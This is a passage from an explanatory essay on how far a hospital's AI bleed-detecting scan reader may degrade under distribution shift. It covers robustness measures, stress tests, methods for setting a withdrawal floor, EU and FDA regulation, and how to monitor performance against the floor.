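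The scan reader has a similar problem, however. To estimate its miss rate at a 60% share from a month with a 10% share, the hospital has to weight each of the 60 new-protocol bleeds more than 13 times as heavily as an old-protocol one. If errors vary about equally within the two groups, the month's 600 bleeds then provide only as much information as 159 bleeds drawn from the shifted mix. The equivalent number is 415 for a floor of 7%, which Model A reaches at a 30% share, and 93 for a floor of 12%. A hospital that wants to tolerate more degradation therefore needs more evidence, and the most efficient way to get it is to test extra scans from the group that is likely to grow.

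### Choosing which changes to allow

A search over every possible change in the mix of patients will include many that no hospital would ever see, so Subbaswamy and colleagues narrow the search by holding some variables fixed. They studied a sepsis diagnosis model trained on emergency records from Hospital A and checked their method against Hospital B, which belonged to the same network and had similar patients. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B.

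Using data from 10,000 patients at Hospital A, the researchers held demographics and disease status fixed, let only test ordering vary, and looked for the worst-off groups of different sizes. In the worst-off 39% of patients, the ordering rate was 23%, so they used the model's accuracy in that group to estimate how badly it might do at Hospital B. Its actual accuracy there was about the same, well within the 95% confidence interval.

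This result is encouraging because the researchers needed nothing from Hospital B except its ordering rate, which a hospital can look up. But the result comes from only one pair of hospitals, and high accuracy is easy to reach when so few patients have sepsis. Only 2.1% of patients at Hospital A had it, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 98% accurate.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the model with qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians commonly use to spot deteriorating patients. The model was more accurate than qSOFA even in the groups of patients where it performed worst, whatever the size of those groups. They also found that the model did worse where doctors tested patients widely instead of selectively, which identified conditions to avoid.

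All of this only changes how common each kind of case is. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also let the cases themselves change, as they would if a scanner added noise. They find the cheapest way to alter the validation data until the average error reaches the limit. In one version, if a case's input moves from *x*₀ to *x* and its weight changes from 1 to *w*, the cost is

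θ₁ × *w* × ‖*x* − *x*₀‖² + θ₂ × (*w* ln *w* − *w* + 1).

The first term penalizes corrupting the input, which moves a distance ‖*x* − *x*₀‖, and the second penalizes making the case more or less common. The correct answer for the case stays the same. An infinite θ₁ rules out corruption and gives Namkoong and colleagues' measure, while an infinite θ₂ allows only corruption. When both are finite, the alteration with the lowest total penalty might combine a moderate rise in new-protocol scans with a little noise on the scans that the tool only just gets right.

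Blanchet and colleagues used this measure to compare three ways of training a small neural network to predict Californians' incomes. Adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately altered inputs, made it most stable against corrupted data. A method that gives extra weight to cases with large errors did best against changes in the mix of cases. Both beat ordinary training. The researchers saw similar patterns when they predicted deaths among Brazilian COVID-19 patients and health insurance coverage.

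They also measured how much change in a single variable each model could tolerate. The income model was unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian, and its accuracy was 72% for the worst-served racial group, compared with 82% overall. Adversarial training that altered only that variable markedly improved the worst-served group's accuracy.

The weak point is the choice of the weights θ₁ and θ₂. Their ratio sets how much noise counts as equal to a given change in the mix, and it can't be determined from the data. A hospital that used this measure would have to justify the ratio or report the result for several ratios.

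### Where the calculations stop working

KL divergence is infinite when *Q* contains something that never occurred in *P*. If the hospital had validated its tool without any new-protocol scans, using it on even one would count as an infinitely large shift, so the measure couldn't distinguish a harmless new protocol from a disastrous one. Namkoong and colleagues think this matters little in practice because they mostly study costs, which can naturally take any value over a wide range. That defence works better for a queue than for a tool that reads scans, because the tool's errors on adults can cover the full range from 0 to 1 without showing anything about how it reads scans of children.

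The expected error for each kind of case also has to stay the same. In a concept shift it doesn't, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that such changes are common in tables of data about people, where important variables are often missing, and that the original data may then provide little information about the new setting. Concept shifts are less of a problem with images, since a change of scanner doesn't change what counts as a bleed. The 60% calculation for the scan reader is therefore more reliable than a similar calculation for a sepsis model that uses blood results.

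Errors can also rise in every group at once. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) covers models that predict who will be admitted to a programme with limited places, where whether one applicant gets in depends on who else applies. As the applicant pool changed, the models got worse at predicting outcomes for familiar and unfamiliar applicants alike. A hospital's own miss rate could rise in a similar way if new-protocol scans took radiologists longer to read and left them less time for the rest. Suppose the miss rate on each protocol rose by 1 percentage point for every 10-point rise in the new protocol's share. If a service started with Model A's miss rates, its overall miss rate would then reach 10% at a share of 35%, well before 60%.

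Several shifts may also arrive together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods for classifying images on 168 pairs of training and test data, with more than 100,000 models in all. They created three kinds of shift:

- A misleading feature, such as a colour, accompanied the right answer in training but not in the test.
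- Some values of a feature were rare in training.
- Some values were missing from training altogether.

Combined shifts were usually worse than single ones. But the misleading feature did more damage than the other two shifts put together, and adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy further. Adding up the declines from separate tests could therefore overstate the damage, but it could also understate it, for instance if noise hid the details that a new protocol already made faint. The hospital needs to test the combinations it expects.

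Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, whereas Blanchet and colleagues warn that robustness to one kind may not carry over. These findings are compatible because Jeon and colleagues' controlled shifts all changed which features appeared in the images and how often, while Blanchet and colleagues compared such changes with corrupted inputs.

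Divergence also doesn't measure how fast a shift happens unless time is part of each observation. In the queueing experiment, each observation was a complete run, so a sudden surge and a gradual one counted as different shifts. For the scan reader, each observation is one scan, and a move from 10% to 60% has a divergence of 0.75 nats whether it takes a day or a year. The hospital has to work out separately whether it could respond in time.

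The hardest problem for a specification is the unit. Namkoong and colleagues start from the floor because people can't reason about the sizes of distribution shifts, but their result is itself the size of a shift. This is fine for comparing two designs, but harder to use day to day, because no hospital instrument displays nats and the same number can describe very different events. A rise in scans of children from 1% to 29% of the total measures about 0.75 nats, the same as Model A's shift to 60%. The number also depends on the choice of divergence. Under the divergence that corresponds to Subbaswamy and colleagues' method, Model A's shift measures ln 6, or 1.79.

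A divergence also doesn't indicate whether a shift makes performance better or worse, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) stresses in discussing how to detect harmful shifts. If the hospital dropped the new protocol entirely, the divergence would be 0.11 nats, more than twice that of a rise to 20%, yet both models' miss rates would fall.

### Graded stress tests

A more practical approach is to degrade the inputs step by step and record when performance falls to the minimum acceptable level. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) did this for a neural network that outlines brain tumours on scans, with five levels of severity for each kind of damage. It scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. Radiotherapy planning generally needs a score of at least 0.75 to 0.86, although no single threshold suits every case.

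With random noise, the score was 0.986 at level 2, 0.486 at level 3 and 0.089 at level 5. Blur, low resolution and compression reduced performance more gradually, and at level 3 most kinds of damage left the score within or near the acceptable range. One severity limit for all kinds of damage would therefore be too strict for blur or too loose for noise. The levels are also too coarse to locate the limit for noise precisely, since it lies somewhere between levels 2 and 3. A hospital would have to test in between to find it, and should treat level 2 as the limit until then.

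*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) uses a finer scale for medical models that answer questions about images. The scale has 15 levels of noise or blur, the last of which is a completely black image. At each level, the researchers count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer. The black image is a useful check because any correct answers can't come from the picture.

A severity level is informative only when it is tied to something outside the test. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured how strongly the standard levels alter ordinary photographs and found that the steps can be uneven. For one camera fault that affects the darkest parts of an image, peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality, was slightly better at level 2 than at level 1, while two other measures got worse at every level. The amount of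 degradation implied by "robust up to level 2" would therefore depend on the measure.

*MedQ-Deg* (2026) bases its damage levels on clinical judgement. Three radiologists viewed a continuous range of each kind of damage and marked the point up to which diagnostic features remained intact, and the point at which diagnosis was difficult but feasible. A hospital could use levels like these to require that its tool stay above the floor on any scan a radiologist can still read comfortably.

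The hospital must also be able to recognize the level when it occurs. Many measures of image quality compare a damaged image with a clean original, which a hospital doesn't have for a patient who moved in the scanner. *CT-DegradBench* (2026) uses CT scans with single and mixed kinds of damage at known levels to test whether software can estimate the severity from the damaged scan alone. Reliable estimates would let a hospital compare each day's scans with the limits from its stress tests.

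Developers often average the results of such tests, which can again hide failures. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of road users, reports two scores separately. One compares a model's errors under a shift with those of a naive method, and the other compares them with those of the same model trained without the shift. But both scores are still averages over all the shifts in the benchmark.

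### Declared operating conditions

Developers can also state in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which the car industry calls an operational design domain. It might limit a self-driving car to certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted the idea to AI components. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to more general systems, such as models that handle both text and images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that a performance requirement depends on a well-defined and validated domain, and that the surrounding system must ensure the model receives only inputs from inside it.

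The domain is difficult to specify, partly because developers often turn to machine learning when nobody can fully specify the inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* suggests that the domain is easier to specify for the system as a whole, because people can measure its position, its speed and the weather around it. For the scan reader, the equivalents would be the scanner model, protocol, slice thickness, radiation dose and patient's age.

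Setting a separate tolerance range for each input condition can allow combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose a hospital validated its tool on thin CT slices at a high dose and on thick slices at a low dose. Separate ranges for thickness and dose would also allow thin slices at a low dose, which is the noisiest combination.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, present a method that avoids this by building the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1 that fades with distance. The method combines the scores as

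score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

Two recorded conditions that each contribute 0.6 give a combined score of 0.84. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers set this threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If they know certain conditions are unacceptable, they can shrink the influence of nearby recorded conditions until the unacceptable ones score close to zero.

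Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data from a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. They declared one region forbidden and compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the acceptable points. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the forbidden region. Their method accepted 4.2% without examples from that region and 0.55% with them.

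The method erred on the side of caution. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions like those on record, it recognized only 59% of test points inside the system's full known domain, because the records did not cover large parts of that domain. For a safety-critical system, rejecting valid conditions is better than accepting invalid ones, though it could send many harmless cases to the fallback. Because the score falls gradually, operators could also set a warning zone before the boundary.

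Christensen and colleagues state that a domain built this way shows where data are plentiful, which may not be where the system is safe. If a hospital has thousands of blurred scans on which its tool performs badly, blurred scans will still lie well inside the domain. The hospital therefore has to measure the miss rate across the domain and remove the parts where it is worse than the floor, which leaves the robustness range.

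### A region over named kinds of change

*Inference Headroom Ratio* (Reinertsen, 2026) reduces the estimate to one number, a system's capacity divided by the sum of the uncertainty and the constraints it faces. In simulations with capacity fixed at 1, the system usually failed when the ratio was below about 1.19. But Reinertsen acknowledges that the three quantities generally can't be observed directly, and the tests used only simulated systems.

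Even in those simulations, the ratio doesn't fix the outcome. Accuracy before random noise was

0.96 − 0.22*U* − 0.18*K* − 0.28*UK*,

where *U* is uncertainty and *K* is constraints, and the system failed below 0.74. With *U* = 0.1 and *K* = 0.8, accuracy is 0.77. With both at 0.45, it is 0.72. The ratio is 1.11 in both cases, but the system fails in only one of them.

The scan reader has the same difficulty. Suppose stress tests show that each step of added image noise raises the miss rate by 1 percentage point for Model A and by 2 points for Model B, on both protocols. The highest share of new-protocol scans that each model can take within the 10% floor is then:

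| Added noise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| 1 step | 50% | 70% |
| 2 steps | 40% | 30% |
| 3 steps | 30% | Over the floor at any share |

Model B tolerates more change in protocol and Model A tolerates more noise, so a single robustness score that ranked one above the other would be wrong for some hospitals. A hospital that plans to move every scanner to the new protocol and keeps image noise low should choose B, while one with ageing scanners might do better with A.

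The specification should therefore define the robustness range as a region like the one in this table, naming each kind of change and measuring it in units that staff can observe. The boundary should come from testing combinations of changes, because their effects may not simply add up as assumed here. The table doesn't include scans of children, so the specification should list them as untested and outside the range.

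## Setting the performance floor

The scan reader's 10% floor is provisional, and the hospital still has to justify or replace it. The hospital could compare the tool with its fallback, start from a level of risk that society tolerates, decide how much of the tool's benefit it can tolerate losing, or set a limit on the disruption patients should have to bear. These methods can give different floors for the same tool.

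### Break-even with the fallback

The simplest reason to withdraw the tool is that patients would do better without it. Earlier calculations assumed that unaided radiologists miss 10% of bleeds. Suppose an audit finds that they actually miss 8%. Withdrawal also has a second cost, because the tool moves suspected bleeds to the front of the reading queue, and without it patients wait longer for treatment. If doctors judge that 50 of these delays do as much harm as one missed bleed, delaying every bleed is about as bad as missing another 2% of them. The fallback is then equivalent to a miss rate of

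8% + 2% = 10%.

A tool that misses more than 10% does more harm than switching it off would, so the floor is 10%. This figure moves whenever the fallback changes, as these invented cases show:

| State of the fallback | Unaided miss rate | Harm from delay | Break-even floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal staffing | 8% | 2 points | 10% |
| One radiologist covering the night | 11% | 5 points | 16% |
| Staff out of practice after years with the tool | 12% | 2 points | 14% |
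| Extra radiologist on call | 7% | 1 point | 8% |

On a badly staffed night, it makes sense to keep using a tool that misses 12% of bleeds, since switching it off would be worse. But if the hospital simply recalculated the floor each year, it could cut its radiologists and then be allowed a less accurate AI. It is more troubling if the radiologists get worse from lack of practice, because the tool itself may be the cause. The longer the hospital uses the tool, the worse the tool can become before anyone has to withdraw it.

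The hospital should therefore calculate the floor from the fallback it has committed to maintain, and have radiologists regularly read some scans without the tool to check that they still miss only 8%. If they miss 12%, the hospital needs to bring the fallback back up to standard without lowering the floor. Until then, a tool that falls below the floor may still be better than the doctors available, so the hospital should keep it running while it brings in outside readers.

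The calculation also depends on how radiologists use the tool. If they still read every scan, find 60% of the bleeds it misses and wrongly dismiss 2% of those it flags, the tool could miss about 20% of bleeds before the whole service did as badly as the fallback. If they have come to trust the tool and find only 20% of the bleeds it misses, that limit falls to about 10%. A hospital that can't be sure its radiologists will stay vigilant should use the lower figure.

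The break-even point is only as precise as the audit used to estimate it. If radiologists missed 16 of 200 bleeds, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%, which puts the floor between 7% and 15%. Under the cautious-end rule from planetary boundaries, the floor would be 7%, but it isn't clear that this is cautious, since withdrawing a good tool also leads to missed bleeds. Auditing more scans to narrow the range would help more than choosing one end of it.

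The main objection to break-even is that it lets the tool lose its entire benefit. The hospital bought a tool that missed 5% of bleeds and would have to keep it even if it came to miss 9.9%. Break-even also can't show whether either option is good enough, because a terrible tool can pass if the fallback is also terrible.

### An absolute level of tolerable risk

A regulator can instead decide how much risk anyone should have to bear, whatever the alternative. The best-known framework is in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document from the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. HSE sorts risks into three regions. It normally rules out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits. A tolerable risk is one that people will run to secure a benefit, such as a job or an electricity supply. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further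 action. For the risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year |

To turn these into a miss rate, suppose that one head scan in ten shows a bleed, and that one missed bleed in 50 leads to a death that prompt detection would have prevented. Someone who has one scan a year then faces a yearly risk of

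10% × miss rate × 2%.

This reaches 1 in 10,000 at a miss rate of 5%. The tool already misses 5%, so any degradation would breach the limit. But unaided radiologists miss 8%, which exposes patients to a risk of 1 in 6,250. If the hospital withdrew the tool when its miss rate reached 6%, it would expose patients to a larger risk, and both risks would be unacceptable. An absolute limit can show that the whole service needs improvement, but it can't justify withdrawing the tool unless the fallback is safer.

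The result is also very sensitive to its inputs. If one missed bleed in 100 leads to a death, the floor doubles to 10%. If the limit applies only to patients who have a bleed, not everyone scanned, the floor drops to 0.5%.

HSE calls its boundaries "merely guidelines" and says the upper limits "rarely bite". It derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In a related document on nuclear power, HSE explains that the limits need not be exactly the same for every industry. Even so, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the 2001 document as widely used in industry.

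Numerical risk limits also don't cover everything people object to. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, partly because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for a simple safety check. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, HSE proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. A flaw in software used by hundreds of hospitals could also harm many people, but HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different kinds of risk.

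The framework's middle region may be its most useful part for an AI system. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a risk there is tolerable only when it is as low as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a supplier couldn't leave a tool at a 9% miss rate just because the floor is 10%. The supplier would have to repair it unless the cost was out of all proportion to the benefit, which would help stop the floor from becoming a target.

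Under the European Union's 2022 rules, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for putting such vehicles on the market. This is based on current accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it is also partly a break-even figure. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

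A limit this low is hard to monitor. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each in use ten hours a day, runs for 3.65 million hours a year. Its operator would need about 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years, to show with 95% confidence that the death rate was below the limit. So the operator would need a second floor for more frequent events, such as near-collisions, and evidence that these events predict deaths. The scan reader misses a bleed about once a day, so its hospital can monitor the harm more directly.

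### A non-inferiority margin

When an effective drug exists, it may be unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug might be cheaper or have fewer side effects. It doesn't have to work better, but it must not be worse by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

Researchers following the FDA's 2016 guidance derive the margin in two steps. They first use past trials to estimate M1, the benefit the existing drug reliably has over a placebo, usually taking the low end of the confidence interval. They then choose M2, the amount of that benefit patients could acceptably lose, which is often half of M1. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for its disadvantage lies entirely below M2.

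For the scan reader, the fallback takes the place of the placebo. The tool misses 5% of bleeds and the fallback is equivalent to 10%, so the benefit is 5 points. If the hospital insists on keeping a share *f* of it,

floor = nominal + (1 − *f*) × benefit.

Keeping half of the benefit gives a floor of 7.5%, and keeping none gives the break-even floor of 10%. If the evidence shows only that the benefit lies between 3 and 7 points, M1 is 3 points, and keeping half gives a floor of 6.5%. A tool with no proven benefit would have no margin to lose, so a hospital has good reason to measure the benefit before relying on the tool.

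This method protects the benefit the hospital paid for, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to withdraw the tool. Patients who don't get the new drug can have the existing one, with its full benefit, whereas patients at a hospital that switches off its AI get the fallback. If the hospital withdrew the tool at 8%, it would give up the remaining 2 points of benefit because 3 had already been lost.

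A non-inferiority margin works better when the hospital is choosing between two versions of the tool. If the supplier offers a faster version that might be more than 2.5 points worse, the hospital can reasonably reject it because it can keep the current one. The hospital should compare any later versions with the original too. The 7.5% level could also be the point at which the supplier must begin a repair while the tool stays in use.

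Small margins require a lot of evidence. If both versions really miss 5% of bleeds, a trial needs about 1,200 bleeds per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2.5-point difference at the usual confidence level. If each bleed goes to only one version, the hospital would need four months to collect enough for both. For a 1.5-point margin, the trial needs about 3,300 per version. Running both versions on the same scans would usually reduce the number of bleeds needed.

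### A maximum tolerable disruption

UK financial regulators also limit how long a disruption may last. Banks, insurers, payment firms and others must identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the maximum disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, and it must include a time limit. In *UK Operational Resilience rules*, Blythe, Phythian-Adams and colleagues trace the requirements to the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England.

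Firms had until the end of March 2022 to identify their services, set tolerances and start mapping and testing, David Bailey of the Prudential Regulation Authority said in a speech that year. They then had three years to make the tolerances achievable. From 31 March 2025, they had to be able to stay consistently within their tolerances during a severe disruption, according to Mondaq's *6 weeks to the operational resilience deadline* (2025).

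A year after that deadline, many firms would still have found this difficult. FCA's *Operational resilience* identifies severe cyber attacks and major outages at outside suppliers as the hardest cases. But the regulator also found good practices in how firms set their tolerances. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) lists among them firms' methods and reasons for setting tolerances, and their records of when they reviewed them. A firm can therefore justify its limit well and still be unable to stay within it, which is why a hospital should rehearse withdrawing its tool.

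To apply the method, the hospital sets a tolerance for finding bleeds, the service that patients depend on, and not just for the tool. Suppose it decides that one incident may cause at most 14 more missed bleeds than normal. With 20 bleeds a day and a nominal miss rate of 5%, the time available depends on how far the tool's performance falls:

| Miss rate during the incident | Extra missed bleeds a day | Time until the limit |
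|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 14 days |
| 15% | 2 | 7 days |
| 75% | 14 | 1 day |

If detection and withdrawal take two weeks, the hospital can tolerate a sudden rise in the miss rate to at most 10%. If they take one week, it can tolerate a rise to 15%. Extra misses also continue to accumulate after withdrawal, because unaided radiologists miss 8% of bleeds, or 0.6 more a day than the tool normally misses. Even if the hospital switched the tool off immediately, it would reach the limit in about 23 days.

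One weakness of the method is that the hospital has to count from the start of the decline, which it may be able to estimate only afterwards. The size of the tolerance is also left to judgement, since the calculation gives no reason to accept 14 extra missed bleeds but not 20.

A tolerance that works for one organisation can also fail when many are disrupted at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the whole financial system, has its own tolerance for disruption to payments. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that the most important firms are expected to consider it when they respond to an incident. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* explains that firms have to deal with their own weaknesses, while the Bank also looks at risks to financial stability. Similarly, if 50 hospitals withdraw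 a shared tool in the same week and all rely on the same company for emergency scan reading, most won't have the fallback they assumed when they set their floors.

### From the floor to the alarm level

The scan reader's hospital chooses 10% as its withdrawal floor, on the basis of break-even. The alarm level has to leave room for any further decline while staff confirm the problem and arrange cover:

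alarm level = floor − speed of decline × response time.

If the miss rate rises by 1 point a week, and detection plus withdrawal takes two weeks, action must start at

10% − 1 × 2 = 8%.

With the same response time, other speeds give other alarm levels:

| Rise in the miss rate | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points a week | 9% |
| 1 point a week | 8% |
| 2 points a week | 6% |
| 2.5 points a week | 5% |

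In the last row, the alarm level equals nominal performance, so the alarm would sound on an ordinary day. The fastest decline the hospital can handle is its tolerated degradation divided by its response time, here 5 / 2 = 2.5 points a week. If it expects a faster decline, it has to respond sooner. For a 2.5-point weekly rise, a one-week response would raise the alarm level to 7.5%.

A stricter alarm level also causes more false alarms. With 140 bleeds a week, a tool with a true miss rate of 5% will have a measured miss rate of 8% or more in about one week in 20 by chance.

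Sometimes the hospital can detect a decline sooner by watching its cause. Suppose it uses Model A and the new protocol's share of bleeds rises by 10 points a week, which adds 1 point a week to the miss rate. If detection and withdrawal take a week each, the 8% alarm level corresponds to a 40% share. But staff can read the share from the scanners' records the same day, without waiting for missed bleeds to be discovered. They can then start withdrawal at a 50% share and finish as the tool reaches its floor.

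No alarm level can prevent a sudden fall in performance. If new scanner software makes the tool miss 35% of bleeds, installing it on every scanner at once breaches the floor immediately. If the hospital first installs it on one of its ten scanners, with equal numbers of bleeds on each, the overall miss rate rises only to 8%. The hospital can then stop the rollout before the other scanners are affected, although patients on the first scanner will already have been at greater risk.

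### What AI rules require

The EU's AI Act leaves the performance floor to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and the measures behind them in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness and requires safeguards against systems that learn from their own biased outputs. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a maximum decline or a rule for withdrawal.

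*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal and technical analysis, interprets the Act's requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. A specification of tolerated degradation fits this interpretation well, but someone still has to decide how large a disruption the system must withstand.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) attributes the delay for stand-alone systems mainly to late technical standards.

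Under the new law, if a provider puts a scan reader on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A decline in performance caused by a change in the data wouldn't bring it under the rules. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and it could use these to ask providers to state a floor.

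Medical devices also remain subject to their own EU laws. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had to accept duties under both sets of rules after the 2026 negotiations. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a pending Commission proposal that would make the device laws the primary framework.

European standards were supposed to fill in the technical detail. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), which are drafting them, decided to speed up the work through what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, has since become a draft on transparency. A July 2026 list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gives its title as "Transparency". The German body DIN still lists it under the old title, but the abstract describes transparency. Accuracy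 and robustness now have separate projects, which began on 4 August 2026 and which DIN lists as parts 4 and 5 of the series. The January 2027 draft is therefore unlikely to define a robustness range.

Even finished standards may not give a numerical performance threshold for the scan reader. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should require providers to demonstrate that the thresholds they choose are appropriate. This requirement would be valuable because a provider could no longer set a floor without justifying it.

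Under the US FDA's August 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make to an AI device, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The plan must include acceptance criteria for updated models, with values that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews. The guidance sets no general limit on how far performance may decline, and an update plan doesn't by itself determine when to withdraw a model that hasn't been updated.

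FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) came closer to that problem. The agency asked companies and hospitals, "How do you define and respond to performance degradation in real-world settings?" It also asked how they weight different measures and over what period they judge performance. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the agency slowly moved from an early idea for a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to detailed recommendations for a device's whole life. Those recommendations could eventually include a method for setting floors, but the request only collected other people's methods.

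### Who should choose

The provider knows the model best, but it sells to hospitals with very different fallbacks and can't calculate break-even for all of them. It also has a commercial interest in keeping the tool in use. The hospital knows its own staff and patients, but the more it depends on the tool, the more it gains from a lenient floor. A regulator has less to gain either way, but would have to set the same floor for a large teaching hospital and a small one with a single radiologist on call.

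Patients have the strongest claim to a say in the floor, because they suffer the missed bleeds. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. Someone who arrives unconscious with a head injury doesn't choose the software that reads the scan. HSE also says its boundaries result from deliberation and negotiation and reflect the values of those affected.

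Sasha Mills of the Bank of England, quoted in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*, expected payment system operators to consult their users and the wider market more when setting impact tolerances. In the EU, the committees that write AI standards will have considerable influence over what counts as appropriate. The European Commission explains that once it has approved a standard and published its reference, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are written.

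Patients can influence the floor without choosing the final percentage. The break-even floor depends on the judgement that 50 delayed diagnoses are as bad as one missed bleed. If patients and doctors together decided that 25 delays were as bad, the harm from delay would double to 4 points and the floor would become 12%. If they decided on 100, the floor would be 9%. Statistical expertise can't determine how many delays are as bad as one missed bleed, and people who have had a bleed, or cared for someone who has, may know things relevant to that judgement that a supplier doesn't.

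One reasonable division of the work is for the regulator to prescribe the method and an outer limit, and for the provider to declare the tool's nominal performance and robustness range. The hospital would measure its fallback and calculate the floor, using weights agreed with patients. Someone outside the radiology department should approve the floor before the tool goes into use and decide on any later request to relax it.

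## Detecting that the floor has been crossed

The hospital has decided to withdraw its scan reader if the tool misses more than 10% of bleeds. Staff can't observe the true miss rate, though. They see only a handful of misses each week, and chance can make the tool look better or worse than it is. The hospital therefore also needs a rule for how much evidence should set off an alarm. The calculations here test against the 10% floor, but the hospital would test against its stricter alarm level in the same way.

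### Why a change in the data isn't enough

A change in the data is the easiest thing to monitor, because software can compare this month's scans with last year's without knowing which ones contain bleeds. Suppose the share of bleeds scanned under the new protocol rises from 10% to 70%. Model A now misses 11% and Model B misses 8%, so only A has crossed the floor. But both models receive the same scans, so a detector that examined only the scans would raise the same alarm for both. It would raise no alarm if a faulty update made the tool worse while the scans stayed the same.

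Adding the true answers doesn't necessarily solve this. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that new cases differ from earlier ones, and set them up to respond to wrong predictions. In one simulation, the share of positive cases rose gradually from 10% to 45%, which did the model little harm. In another, it rose gradually from 50% to 85%, which did a lot of harm. The evidence built up similarly in both. When a harmful shift was already present at the start of monitoring, the method couldn't detect it because there was no better period to compare it with. Even after the method detects a shift, the evidence can fade as the changed data become part of the baseline. A safety monitor needs a fixed reference point, such as performance at validation or an absolute floor.

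### A test that can run every day

The hospital could check each week whether the miss rate is significantly above 10%. But the chance of a false alarm grows with each check, just as it does when many groups have separate floors. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, which is still acceptable, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Analysts can compensate by making each test stricter, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that simple corrections ignore the overlap between successive tests on the same growing dataset, so real declines take longer to detect.

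Their own test works as follows:

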